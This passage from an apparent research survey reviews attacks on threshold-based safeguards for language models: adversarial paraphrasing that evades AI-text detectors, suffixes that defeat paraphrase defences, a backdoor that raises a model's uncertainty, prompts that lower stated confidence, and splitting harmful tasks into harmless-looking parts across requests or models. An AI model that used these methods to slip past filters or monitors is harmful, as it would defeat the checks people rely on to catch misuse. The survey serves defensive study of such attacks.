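Newer detectors withstand ordinary paraphrase better. Cheng, Sadasivan and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Paraphrasing*, found that a simple paraphrase raised the detection rate of Fast-DetectGPT by 15% relative to its starting level. When they used a detector's scores to steer the paraphrase towards human-looking text, the rate fell by 99%. The average reduction across eight detectors was 88%, mostly with a slight loss of quality.

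The attacker used a different detector from Fast-DetectGPT to guide the attack, so did not need access to the target. Cheng and colleagues suggest this works because every good detector has to give human writing a low score, so text that one detector scores as human will tend to get a low score from the others. If they are right, hiding which detector is in use gives little protection.

In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) ran DIPPER again against nine detectors, with thresholds set to flag 1% of unaltered human documents.

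| Detector | AUROC, original | AUROC, paraphrased | Detected, original | Detected, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.854 | 0.935 | 74% | 68% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.828 | 0.913 | 69% | 59% |
| Plain log-likelihood | 0.752 | 0.693 | 21% | 6% |
| RADAR (trained) | 0.874 | 0.857 | 24% | 21% |

Paraphrase raised the AUROC of five detectors, including the first two here, but lowered the detection rate of all nine, so a higher AUROC does not mean that the attack helped the defender. Both results can occur because DIPPER makes the scores of machine texts more uniform. Texts that scored far below the threshold move above most human writing, which raises the AUROC, while some that scored above the threshold fall just below it, which lowers the detection rate.

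Replacing words with synonyms hurt the likelihood-based detectors more than DIPPER did, though it changed only about a fifth of the words and preserved the meaning better. Detection by Binoculars fell from 74% to 30%. Machine text consists largely of high-probability words, so almost any substitute is less likely. Detection by RADAR, which was trained on examples instead of computing likelihoods, fell only from 24% to 16%.

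Shill and Nandi conclude that "incidental" paraphrasing no longer works against most detectors but that paraphrasing designed for evasion still does. Other recent results are consistent with this. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026), rewriting text with a Mistral model often made it easier to detect. *StealthRL* (2026) trained a paraphraser to evade detectors, and their average detection rate was then below 3% at a false positive rate of 1%. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested "humanizers", tools that rewrite machine text to pass as human, on scientific abstracts. Detectors then caught fewer than 4% of the machine rewrites.

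Changing the threshold would not have helped those detectors. One of them, Pangram, flagged about 15% of recent original abstracts and about 80% of abstracts that an AI had lightly edited. Both figures stayed roughly the same at thresholds from 0.4 to 0.6. Some of the recent originals may have had AI help, so the 15% may not all be false positives.

### Comparing content instead of likelihood

Krishna and colleagues proposed a defence whose score changes less when a text is reworded. The model's provider stores everything the model writes. To check a text, the provider computes its similarity to every stored output and flags the text if the highest similarity exceeds a fixed threshold.

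At a false positive rate of 1%, this method caught 97.8% of GPT-2's most heavily paraphrased answers to long questions, while DetectGPT caught 7.6%. The method worked best with a keyword search, which beat using a neural network to compare meanings. Presumably a paraphrase has to keep names and technical terms, and these are enough to find the original.

Larger databases contain more accidental matches. As the database grew from 1 million to 15 million outputs, detection of paraphrased Wikipedia-style text fell from 90.0% to 80.4%. A provider also has to store the outputs it generates for users, and can recognise only text from its own model.

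Sadasivan and colleagues then attacked this defence. The detector caught nearly everything after one paraphrase but less than 60% after five, because each round moved the content a little further from the stored version. They also showed that a malicious teacher could get a student's own essay flagged by asking the model to paraphrase it, which places a near-copy in the database. This attack succeeded every time in their tests.

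### A limit on every detector

Sadasivan and colleagues also asked how good any detector could be, whatever score it used. Their answer depends on the total variation distance (TV) between machine text and human text:

TV(M, H) = ½ · Σ |M(x) − H(x)|

where M(x) and H(x) are the probabilities that the machine and a human would write the text x, and the sum runs over all possible texts. TV is 0 if the two write identically and 1 if no text could come from both.

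Suppose only three texts exist. The machine writes them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and people write them with probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. Then TV is ½ · (0.2 + 0 + 0.2) = 0.2. The best a detector can do is flag the first text, which catches 50% of machine writing and 30% of human writing. The gap of 20 percentage points equals TV, and no other rule has a larger one. In general,

detection rate ≤ false positive rate + TV

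so at TV = 0.2 and a false positive rate of 1%, no detector catches more than 21% of machine text.

AUROC, the chance that a random machine text scores higher than a random human one, is the average detection rate over all false positive rates from 0 to 1. Averaging the limit above, and capping detection at 100%, gives the theorem:

AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

The limit on AUROC is 0.68 at TV = 0.2, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing, and 0.875 at TV = 0.5. Even a detector with a high AUROC can fall short of what a school would need. Catching 90% of machine text at a false positive rate of 1% requires a TV of at least 0.89, where the limit is 0.994.

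The theorem is sound, but its importance depends on the value of TV for real text, which nobody can measure directly because there are too many possible texts. Sadasivan and colleagues estimated TV on a simplified vocabulary of five token classes and found that it was lower for larger GPT-2 models. Mitchell and colleagues objected that DetectGPT still did well on the largest public models of the time, so TV may not track model size closely. Krishna and colleagues pointed out that the limit doesn't apply to their database, because it relies on a record of what the model wrote and not on differences in style.

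An attacker can try to lower TV. *On the Indistinguishability of Human v/s AI Generated Text* (2026) proves a bound on TV for repeated rewriting by a process fitted to a sample of human text. The bound shrinks by a constant factor with each batch of rounds until it reaches a floor, which is lower for larger samples.

The theorem applies to prompt filters because it holds for any two distributions, including distributions of scores. The sets of harmful and harmless requests may not overlap, in which case the TV between them is 1 and a careful reader could separate them perfectly. But a threshold uses only s(x). If attackers choose wordings whose perplexities are distributed like those of ordinary prompts, the TV between the two score distributions is near zero, and no choice of t does much better than chance.

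### More samples from the same source

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that the limit is much less severe when a detector can use several texts from one source. The TV between a collection of n independent human texts and one of n independent machine texts approaches 1 exponentially in n. The number of texts needed for a given AUROC is proportional to 1/TV², where TV is the single-text TV, so if an attacker cuts it to a tenth, detection remains possible but needs about a hundred times as many texts.

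The detector in the example with three texts flags 50% of machine writing and 30% of human writing, and those rates are too close to judge a single text. Over 100 texts from one account, it would flag about 50 if a machine wrote them and about 30 if a person did. Each count would typically vary by about 5 by chance, so a limit of 40 flagged texts would misjudge roughly 2% of accounts of each kind.

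Chakraborty and colleagues raised a simple detector's AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97 by giving it two passages instead of one. If the scores followed a bell curve, a second independent passage would raise it only to about 0.81, so something else, perhaps the training on pairs, probably contributed. In another test, paraphrase lowered detection by about 15%, but longer passages remained easier to detect than short ones.

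The two sides address different questions. Chakraborty and colleagues consider a social media account with hundreds of posts, so a teacher with one essay can't use their result. A longer text only partly makes up for having few samples, since *Who Wrote This?* (2026) notes that the error need not approach zero as a text gets longer. Both results also treat human writing as a single known distribution. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) objects that writing varies between people and that the detector does not know how a particular student normally writes.

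To defend an abstaining filter against paraphrasing, a provider could add up weak evidence across all the messages from an account instead of scoring each message alone. An attacker could respond by sending few messages or spreading them over many accounts.

### Paraphrasing as a defence

Defenders can use paraphrase too. The gibberish suffixes that GCG produces work only in their exact wording, so Jain and colleagues had ChatGPT reword each prompt before the protected model received it. A good paraphrase removes the suffix from an attack but preserves the meaning of a harmless request.

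| Model | Attack success, no defence | With paraphrase | Harmful request alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco 7B | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca 7B | 96% | 88% | 95% |

On Vicuna and Guanaco, the defence removed nearly all of the suffix's effect. It did almost nothing for Alpaca, because Alpaca complied with most harmful requests even without the suffix, and a faithful paraphrase of a harmful request is still harmful. The small improvement came from cases where ChatGPT refused to paraphrase the request.

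Paraphrasing lowered the quality of answers to honest users by about 10% on Vicuna and Alpaca and by 15% on Guanaco, partly because ChatGPT sometimes answered an instruction instead of rewording it. Jain and colleagues therefore recommend paraphrasing only the prompts that a detector has flagged, so that a user whose prompt is flagged by mistake gets a somewhat worse answer instead of none.

Paraphrase can also make a detector's score vary less across wordings. *GradEscape* (2025) tested paraphrasing texts before building a detector of machine-written text. Attacks then evaded detection less than 20% of the time on one dataset and less than 10% on the others, except for the study's own attack on one dataset. Shill and Nandi did not succeed with a defence built on DIPPER, which leaves its own signature on the text it rewrites.

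The defence is vulnerable because the paraphraser takes the attacker's text as input. Jain and colleagues showed that an attacker with full access to a paraphrasing model could make it return an adversarial string unchanged. Kim and colleagues tested this fully on their Purple Problem, where the model must never write the word "purple". Against ordinary GCG suffixes, paraphrasing prevented the word 100% of the time on Llama-IT and Vicuna and 99.6% of the time on Llama 2 Chat. They then designed an attack that also made the paraphraser return the suffix intact, and the defence's success rate fell to 10.2% on Llama-IT, 37.5% on Vicuna and 17.9% on Llama 2 Chat.

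The attackers in that test knew the whole system, and Jain and colleagues expected the attack to be harder for someone who could not inspect the paraphraser. But Kim and colleagues attacked without a new search against the paraphraser. They reused suffixes that already worked on the protected model and added an ordinary written instruction, so keeping the paraphraser's parameters secret would probably not have stopped their attack.

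## Thresholds on the model's own uncertainty

An uncertainty filter scores the model's answer, whereas a perplexity filter scores the wording of the prompt. An attacker can therefore change the uncertainty score only by changing how the model responds, which seems harder than rewording a request. However, uncertainty is a sign of error rather than harm, and a model can give a wrong or harmful answer confidently.

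### Does uncertainty reveal unsafe answers?

The best evidence that a threshold on the model's own uncertainty can filter out unsafe replies comes from Tomani and colleagues. On one set of attack prompts, a threshold on the answer's log-likelihood withheld 99% of unsafe replies and 10% of safe ones from the Llama 2 model trained on human feedback. On the other set, it withheld 70% of unsafe replies and 30% of safe ones.

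All the safe replies in the safety experiment were replies to attack prompts, so it did not measure how many ordinary requests the same threshold would block. These figures are therefore not false positive rates in the usual sense. The main results also sort safe replies from unsafe ones by keywords, using a method other researchers had developed to detect stock refusal phrases, and a user loses almost nothing when a refusal is withheld.

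That number could be high. Tomani and colleagues define the score as the sum of the negative log-probabilities of all the tokens in a reply, without dividing by length. A refusal of 30 predictable tokens, averaging 0.1 each, scores 3. A helpful reply of 300 tokens averaging 0.3 scores 90, and so does a harmful reply of the same length and predictability. A threshold between 3 and 90 therefore separates the refusal from both the helpful reply and the harmful one.

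Results for a third model fit this explanation. Vicuna, a version of Llama 2 trained on users' conversations with a chatbot, refused far less consistently, and the same score had an AUROC of 0.44 on one set and 0.68 on the other.

The attack prompts came from published collections, so this was a static test. An attacker who knew about the score would want the model to assign a high probability to its harmful reply. GCG already optimizes for this in the reply's opening words, so it might lose less effectiveness when evading this filter than it did when evading a perplexity filter on prompts.

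### Confident errors

A wrong answer can score below the threshold without any attack. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) studied errors that three open models made on factual questions they could answer. The researchers first checked that a model consistently answered a question correctly when asked directly, then put the same question in other harmless prompts and collected the mistakes.

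To test whether the model had the knowledge, researchers adjusted its internal activity to favour true answers. This removed up to 22% of the errors on questions the model had answered correctly before, and less than 8% on questions it had not.

Simhi and colleagues found that models with and without instruction training made some mistakes with high certainty even though they could produce the right answer. These mistakes recurred across prompts more consistently than other errors did, and methods that reduced errors well on average did disproportionately badly on them. The prompts were not adversarial, but if a harmless change of prompt can turn a correct answer into a confident mistake, a deliberate search should find more such changes.

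Confident errors also limit how far a developer can lower the error rate by tightening the threshold. Suppose 400 out of 1,000 answers have a semantic entropy of zero, and 80 of those 400 are wrong. The strictest threshold that returns any answers returns all 400, with an error rate of 20%. A developer who wants an error rate of 5% cannot get it with any threshold on this score that returns answers.

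Phillips and colleagues found such a floor in practice. On biomedical questions, entropy-based scores could bring the error rate of Ministral 8B, a small model from 2024, down to 15% or less only if the system answered almost nothing. When the researchers tuned the threshold to a strict target error rate, the actual rate on new questions stayed well above it.

Their remedy was to add a second score from a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity and predicts whether the answer will be correct. The probe gave different scores to answers that semantic entropy scored alike. It performed better than semantic entropy on a Qwen model (AUROC 0.89 against 0.84) but worse on a Llama model (0.81 against 0.88), and combining the two scores usually beat either alone. On the hardest medical questions, the combination did not reliably help semantic entropy meet its error targets.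 Training the probe also requires answers already marked right or wrong.

Both studies used models of 3 to 9 billion parameters and short factual questions, so larger models may make confident errors at different rates. The studies still weaken the general case for using uncertainty as a safety score. The Llama 2 result depended on unsafe replies being unusual for that model, but an unwanted answer need not be unusual.

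### Two directions of attack

An attacker can lower the uncertainty score on wrong answers so that they get past the threshold, or raise it on right answers to cause forced abstention, in which the system stops serving legitimate users.

In this example with invented figures, a model gives six answers, each with a stated confidence from 0 to 100. The system scores each answer as 100 minus its confidence and withholds any answer that scores above t = 30.

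| Answer | Correct? | Confidence | Score | Score after lowering it on errors | Score after raising it on right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 95 | 5 | 5 | 35 |
| B | Yes | 90 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| C | Yes | 80 | 20 | 20 | 50 |
| D | No | 60 | 40 | 15 | 40 |
| E | Yes | 55 | 45 | 45 | 65 |
| F | No | 40 | 60 | 25 | 60 |

Without an attack, the system returns A, B and C, all correct. After the first attack, it also returns D and F, so two of its five answers are wrong. After the second attack alone, it returns nothing. If an attacker used both, the system would return only D and F.

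The model gets four answers out of six right in every case. A developer who monitored only its accuracy would see no change.

Forced abstention can also lead to the other kind of failure, returning a wrong answer. A developer whose system has stopped answering will be tempted to raise t. In the last column, a threshold of 50 brings back A, B and C, but it also lets through D, a wrong answer that the old threshold withheld and whose score the attacker did not change.

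An attacker who wants to force abstention only needs to move the model's uncertainty score across the threshold, so a defense cannot rely on the premise that changing the score would spoil the attack.

### More confident in errors than in correct answers

In *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) attacked image classifiers by slightly changing each picture to lower the classifier's confidence if its label was right and raise it if the label was wrong. The attack never changes the label, so accuracy stays the same.

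Such an attack needs smaller changes than an ordinary adversarial image does, because it can spoil the ranking without moving any image across the boundary between two classes. It only has to make the model more confident in some wrong predictions than in some correct ones. The attack can also partly succeed, since each error that overtakes a correct answer does some damage.

The image classifier EfficientNet was right on 77.7% of test pictures both before and after the attack. The attack had full access to the model and changed the pictures by at most 0.5% of the brightness range, yet it moved almost all the errors to the top of the confidence ranking. A user who accepted only the 20% most confident predictions would have found nearly all of them wrong. This is close to the worst possible ranking, since the classifier was wrong on about 22% of pictures.

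Galil and El-Yaniv also attacked models they could query only for labels, using substitute models to work out the changes. The table gives the error rate among accepted predictions, averaged over every level of coverage. A score that ranked predictions at random would give the overall error rate, shown in the second column.

| Uncertainty score | Overall error | No attack | Changes up to 0.5% | Changes up to 5% |
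|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class probability (MobileNetV2) | 28% | 9.0% | 23.7% | 31.8% |
| Entropy over 30 dropout runs (MobileNetV2) | 28% | 9.5% | 21.3% | 27.5% |
| Average of five ResNet50 models | 22% | 6.4% | 18.2% | 29.1% |

The smaller attack removed most of the value of all three scores, and the larger one made two of them worse than useless. Dropout resisted the attacks slightly better than the plain class probability. In a separate test where the attacker had full access, larger ensembles were more resistant than small ones. The smaller changes raised the ensemble's average error to 27.9% when the attacker's substitute models shared its design, compared with 18.2% when they didn't, so the defender benefits if the attacker doesn't know what kind of model to imitate.

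Against dropout, the larger attacks did more damage when they targeted the ordinary class probability and ignored the entropy score. Carlini and Wagner had similarly broken the 2017 dropout detector by leaving its uncertainty score out of the attack's objective.

Even SelectiveNet, a classifier trained specifically to abstain, was vulnerable. It has a separate output for rejecting pictures. Under attack, the error rate on accepted pictures rose from 0.67% to 8.29% in one version.

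These measurements hold coverage constant, as though the user chose a new threshold after the attack. If t stays fixed, the attacker could also change coverage, as in the six-answer example.

The attacker's main obstacle is that they must know which predictions are right. Galil and El-Yaniv suggest that the attacker could judge this with an accurate model of their own, or may not care. Someone trying to bankrupt a lender, for example, could raise the model's confidence in every approval and lower it in every rejection. With a chatbot this obstacle is often small, because the attacker can look up the answer to a factual question beforehand.

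### A backdoor that creates doubt

An attacker who can alter the model itself has an easier task. They can train in a backdoor, which is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In *Uncertainty is Fragile*, Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2024) built a backdoor that raises the model's uncertainty without changing its answer.

The questions were multiple-choice, and the model assigns a probability to each option. Suppose it gives one of six options a probability of 0.95 and each of the others 0.01, for an entropy of 0.28. If the trigger changes these probabilities to 0.20 and 0.16, the model still picks the same option, but the entropy rises to 1.79, almost the maximum for six options. A system with any threshold strict enough to be useful would then withhold the answer.

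Training on 2,000 general questions was enough to plant the backdoor. With the simplest trigger, uncertainty rose on 100% of test questions for three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and on 97.2% for a 34-billion-parameter model. Accuracy on questions without the trigger hardly changed, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the backdoor. The backdoor also mostly worked on biomedical questions, though its success rate on Mistral 7B fell to 57.2%.

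Those rates overstate the effect on a fixed threshold, because Zeng and colleagues counted any rise in uncertainty as a success, however small. The training aimed for a nearly even spread, so many of the rises were probably large, but the success rate alone does not show how many answers would have crossed a given t.

They tried three defences on Mistral 7B, where the attack had succeeded every time. Further training on clean questions left the success rate at 100%. Deleting words that raised the prompt's perplexity lowered it to 98%. Removing the 20% of parameters closest to zero worked best, but only lowered it to 76.8%.

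The threat model is demanding because the attacker must fine-tune the model and then get somebody to use it. That is a realistic worry for a company that downloads a modified open model from a stranger, but much less so for one that uses a major provider's model directly. Some of the triggers were ordinary features of phrasing or style that an honest user's question might happen to contain, so the attacker would not have to be present when the system abstained.

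### Attacks on stated confidence

*On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (Obadinma and Zhu, 2025) reports the most direct tests on language models without a backdoor. The attacks target the confidence that a model states in words, which a developer can obtain from any chatbot. The attacker changes the prompt, keeping nearly the same meaning, to try to make the stated confidence as low as possible.

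Obadinma and Zhu began with existing attacks that aim only to make a model misjudge the sentiment of a sentence. These attacks lowered accuracy but changed stated confidence by at most 5%. They describe confidence as generally robust to these attacks, but for a system that abstains, this robustness is a failure. The answers became less reliable, so a good uncertainty score should have risen. If the score barely moves, a threshold on it lets the extra errors through, so an attacker who wants wrong answers returned may not need to attack the confidence at all.

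A second experiment supports this reading. The researchers deleted words from each question, starting with the most important. The answers kept changing, but average confidence stayed within 15% of its original level even when most of the question was gone.

Their own attacks did lower confidence, by up to 30% in the worst combination of model, dataset and way of asking. Two methods that alter words in the user's question lowered average confidence by 5.8 and 7.6 points out of 100. The larger models tested, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, lost 4 to 7 points.

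The 30% came from a different method, which adds the same optimised text to the system prompt for every question. The table shows the average fall in confidence, in points, for two versions of this method and for a control that adds random words related to confidence.

| Text added to the instructions | Llama 3 8B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Optimised words | 10.3 | 1.6 |
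| Optimised readable text | 3.4 | 6.7 |

Optimisation mattered, but neither version worked well on both models. This attack also requires access to the developer's instructions, which an ordinary user does not have.

The answers also changed often, which Obadinma and Zhu count as a further success, but much of the damage to answers came from adding irrelevant words of any kind. On Llama, the optimised words changed 56% of the answers that had been right, and random words, used as a control, changed 45%.

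Changed answers also complicate the evidence for forced abstention. If an attack makes a right answer wrong and lowers the model's confidence, the system should withhold the answer. The largest falls in confidence occurred where the answer changed. But the researchers also tried attacks aimed only at confidence and found that the vulnerability did not depend strongly on a change of answer, so some of the effect is forced abstention in the strict sense. They set no threshold and did not report how many right answers a working system would have withheld.

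That number would depend on how close the answers' confidence scores were to t. When asked only for an answer and a confidence score, GPT-3.5 gave an average confidence of about 95, and one attack lowered it by 0.3 points on questions about common misconceptions. A system that required a confidence of 70 would have been almost unaffected. When Llama 3 8B rated its confidence in each reasoning step, one attack lowered its average from 83.6 to 61.4 on questions that need several steps. The same system would have withheld many of those answers. The prompting method that gives the most varied, and so the most useful, confidence scores was also the easiest to attack.

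Common defences were mostly ineffective, and one lowered confidence further. Obadinma and Zhu tested paraphrasing, which had worked well against GCG, on prompts that contained their readable attack text. On medical questions where Llama gave only an answer and a confidence, paraphrasing these prompts lowered average confidence by 34.5 points, a larger drop than the attack alone caused in any Llama setting. SmoothLLM, which makes small random changes to the prompt, altered the confidence on most clean questions too. A perplexity filter and a commercial-style prompt scanner missed most of the attacks. All these defences were designed to stop jailbreaks, not to keep confidence stable.

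The models in this study date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may state their confidence more sensibly. But phrases that openly told the model how confident to be changed its confidence far more than the disguised attacks did, which suggests a problem that better calibration would not fix. When a model reads text from outsiders, as agents do, anyone who can insert an instruction into that text may be able to set the confidence score directly.

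### Semantic entropy and agreement between samples

Scores based on several samples look harder to manipulate, because the attacker has to influence all the answers together. Tomani et al. and Phillips et al. tested semantic entropy, but without an adaptive attacker. Zeng et al. attacked the entropy of a single multiple-choice answer, and Obadinma and Zhu attacked stated confidence. None of the four studies shows how well semantic entropy would resist an adaptive attacker.

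Obadinma and Zhu included one method that samples several answers, but it averages their stated confidence instead of measuring how much they agree. Averaging gave no protection. On Llama 3 8B, the word-level attack lowered confidence on the misconceptions questions by 10.8 points with averaging and 4.1 points without. Part of the difference may be chance, because a search that keeps the lowest of many noisy measurements will find some low ones even if the attack has no effect.

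The formula for semantic entropy suggests that causing a system to abstain is easier than preventing it from abstaining. Suppose a system samples ten answers and abstains when the entropy is above 0.3. If nine answers agree and one differs, the entropy is 0.33, so one differing answer is enough to make the system abstain.

If a system abstains whenever any of ten sampled answers disagrees with the others, a model that answers correctly 99% of the time will cause it to abstain about 10% of the time. If an attack lowers the model's accuracy to 91%, the system abstains 61% of the time, even though the model would still answer correctly in about nine cases out of ten.

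Getting a wrong answer accepted takes a much larger shift, because all ten samples have to agree in meaning. If the model gives a particular wrong answer half the time, the chance that all ten samples give it is about one in a thousand. The attacker would have to raise the probability of that answer to 95% for it to be accepted 60% of the time.

A strict threshold on sampled answers is therefore most vulnerable to attacks that force the model to abstain, and loosening it shifts the risk towards accepting wrong answers. The calculation assumes that the samples are independent. It doesn't account for how hard it is to shift the model's probabilities, which only an experiment could measure, or for questions that the model already gets confidently wrong without an attack.

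### Forced abstention through input filters

Attackers can also force abstention through input filters if they can add text to what someone else submits, for example through a web page, shared document or email that an agent reads. Researchers spent years developing fluent attacks that stay under a perplexity threshold, but an attacker can exceed one with a string of random characters, without knowing t.

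The windowed filter is the most vulnerable, because ten odd tokens can make it block a 10,000-token document while barely changing the document's average. The choice of filter determines which of the two attacks is easier.

False alarms disrupt agents most, since one may end a whole task. A developer can limit the damage by removing the flagged passage or sending it to a second check instead of stopping the task. The attacker then gains less from a false alarm, but a real attack gets through if the second check misses it.

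### Training for stable uncertainty

A developer could also try to train the model so that its uncertainty rises when small changes to the input would alter its answer. Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Sensitivity-Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models*, propose this together with a new score for abstaining:

SUA(x) = S(x) − λ · H(x)

S(x) is the average change in the model's predictions when the input x is slightly reworded, H(x) is the entropy of its predictions, and λ sets their relative weight. The system abstains when the score SUA(x) exceeds a threshold. In one example, S(x) is 0.34, H(x) is 0.02 and λ is 1, which gives a score of 0.32. This indicates a fragile answer that the model appears certain about.

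On factual questions, the trained model's score predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.62 for an ordinary model's entropy and 0.66 for agreement between samples. When each system answered 80% of the questions, accuracy was 85% with the trained score, 79% with entropy and 82% with agreement. The paper describes its benchmarks only in general terms, so these figures are hard to check. The test inputs were also reworded in the same kinds of ways as the training inputs, and nobody searched for inputs that would defeat the new score.

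Under this formula, such a search might succeed by finding a false answer that the model gives with high confidence and repeats when the prompt is reworded. The answer's sensitivity and entropy are near zero, so its score is too, and the system returns it. The confident errors that Simhi and colleagues found to be consistent across prompts are of this type. High entropy makes the score negative, so the rule also returns answers with clear signs of uncertainty unless the developer adds a second threshold on entropy.

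Hiremath and Hiremath present a theorem that is meant to bound the error under the worst permitted change to the input. To get from the theorem to their score, they replace the largest change in the model's predictions with the average change, which can be much smaller, so the bound does not follow. If one rewording in a thousand reverses an answer, the average change is close to zero, but an adaptive attacker looks for that rewording.

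## Decomposition: harm spread over several harmless requests

The third premise in the case for thresholds is that a single input or answer is the right thing to score. A paraphrase attack is consistent with this premise, because a careful reader would still recognize the reworded request as harmful. In a decomposition attack, the attacker splits the task into requests that each look harmless, then combines the answers. If the parts really are harmless, even a careful reader couldn't detect the attack by examining each one separately.

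Suppose a family's shared assistant must keep a surprise party secret from the guest of honour. She asks whether her favourite restaurant has a free table on Saturday, whether her sister is busy that evening, and whether her two oldest friends are busy then. The assistant should answer questions like these, and no single answer gives the party away, but all three together probably do.

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, define the attack formally. An attacker with a harmful goal h sends requests q₁, …, q_k that together are enough to accomplish h, although no single request is. They call a message mₜ contextually harmful when

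P(h | mₜ) ≈ 0 but P(h | m₁, …, mₜ) → 1

so the message reveals almost nothing about the goal alone and nearly everything when read after the earlier ones. A perfect single-request score would estimate the first probability exactly, and would therefore be close to zero for every part. Lowering t far enough to catch the parts would also block everyone who sends the same requests for ordinary reasons. The attacker has no need to manipulate the score, so making it harder to manipulate would not help.

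### Filtering as a security problem

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, gave an early general argument that filters cannot stop this. They treat a filter as a function that passes a text if it belongs to a permitted set and otherwise replaces it, for instance with a refusal. A forbidden text w can often be written as

w = S(e₁, …, eₙ)

where the e's are permitted pieces and S is the structure that joins them. An attacker who knows S can ask for each piece in a separate conversation. The filter can confirm that every piece is permitted, but it has no access to the other pieces or to S. They point out that Isaac Asimov had described the same loophole in his fictional laws of robotics, with several robots each doing an innocent-looking part of a poisoning.

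In their worst case, a service that can return only two different texts could still leak any forbidden document one bit at a time, if the model follows instructions well enough. Real attacks are more constrained because the attacker must already know S. A chatbot that supplies the letters of a document tells the attacker nothing, since arranging them requires knowing the document. Decomposition is dangerous only to the extent that the pieces contain knowledge or work the attacker could not have supplied.

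A provider that restricts its service to a fixed list of inputs and outputs could in principle check every combination of permitted answers in advance. Glukhov and colleagues expect this to take an unreasonable amount of computation. A list of only 1,000 answers has about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ different sets of six.

They conclude that developers should treat misuse as a computer security problem and rely on measures such as access controls and user monitoring rather than on a better classifier. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) adds that tests should measure how much a model's answers help someone infer dangerous information, whether or not any single answer is dangerous. It also warns that proper defences will inevitably make the model less useful to honest users.

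### Combining two safe models

An attacker can get the pieces from different models. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) studies an attacker with access to a capable frontier model that refuses harmful requests and a weak open model that complies but often lacks the skill. Many harmful tasks have a difficult part that is harmless and an easy part that is harmful, so the attacker gives the difficult part to the frontier model and the easy part to the weak one.

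One of their experiments used 300 tasks, each requiring a program that did a useful job but contained a deliberate security flaw. GPT-4 judged the results. The table shows success rates with Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's most capable model at the time, as the frontier model.

| Weak model | Alone, in one step | Alone, doing both parts | Combined with Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 2.0% | 3.3% | 42.7% |
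| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 17.0% | 49.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 16.3% | 31.3% |

Claude 3 Opus alone never succeeded, because it nearly always refused. Splitting the task barely helped a weak model working alone, so most of the gain came from the frontier model. The gain was much smaller for Mixtral, which could already do a quarter of the tasks.

These models are now old and the tasks were synthetic, but the argument does not depend on either fact, since the frontier model only wrote an ordinary program in each task. As Jones and colleagues put it, even a perfectly aligned model can enable misuse this way without ever producing a harmful output. Letting the request through is the correct decision for a filter on that model.

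### How harmless are the parts?

A perfect filter would miss a real attack if each part were harmless, but it would catch parts that only look harmless. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) built a benchmark called DecompBench to test this on agents. It has 253 harmful tasks in eight categories, such as data theft and financial crime, set in a simulated office with databases, messaging and file storage. They started from 101 handwritten task outlines, each a graph of dependent steps, and filled in the steps from a catalogue of 335 individually neutral actions. A language model then split each task into three to nine subtasks, with a mean of six.

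To check that the subtasks were benign, they showed each one, without the other subtasks or the overall goal, to three guard models (safety classifiers such as Llama Guard). The models labelled 97.3%, 96.5% and 97.0% of subtasks benign. People then checked a random sample of 150 subtasks and agreed with the three models on 94.7%, 98.7% and 97.3%.

Seven agents attempted each task whole and then in parts, with their conversation history cleared between subtasks.

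| Agents | Refusals, whole task | Refusals, in parts | Attack success, whole task | Attack success, in parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 | 88–96% | 6–17% | at most 3% | 43–68% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 24% | 2% | 16% | 32% |

Refusing any one subtask counted as a refusal. Between 68% and 97% of failures on split tasks occurred because the agent could not operate the software. A small model with its safety training removed refused nothing but completed none of the whole tasks, so the attacker did need a capable agent. *Monitoring LLM Agents for Sequentially Contextual Harm* had reported a similar effect on an older model, GPT-4o, whose refusal rate fell from 50% to 10% when harmful tasks were split into parts.

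Some subtasks relied on material that earlier ones had left in the agent's workspace, so a filter that read the workspace as well as the request might have classified them differently than the guard models did. A filter also has several chances to flag a task that is split into subtasks. If a guard model flagged each subtask independently with probability 3%, it would flag at least one of six in 17% of tasks. That would be useful only if it flagged ordinary office work much less often.

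For *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) wrote 50 multiple-choice biology questions that safety-trained models usually refuse and weak models get wrong. GPT-5 answered 1% of them correctly when asked directly and 19% under the best of four jailbreaks. When a weak model split each question, put the parts to GPT-5 and combined the replies, it got 51% right, compared with about 30% when it answered the parts itself. GPT-5 answered only about half of the parts, so many of them evidently still looked suspicious.

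Llama Guard 3 could barely distinguish these parts from the parts of questions that models answer freely, with an AUROC of 0.60. Training it on a fifth of the prompts raised this to 0.76, and raised its AUROC on jailbreaks from 0.71 to 0.89. A perfect decomposition would leave no signal in any single request, but these were imperfect, so a defender can try to combine the weak signals from several requests.

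### Adding up suspicion

The obvious remedy is to keep a running total for each user:

abstain if s(x₁) + s(x₂) + … + s(xₙ) > T

Suppose an attacker sends six requests that score 0.2 each, so all of them pass a single-request limit of 0.8. With a limit of T = 1.0 on the user's total score, the fifth request brings the total to the limit and the sixth exceeds it, so the filter stops the attack before it is complete.

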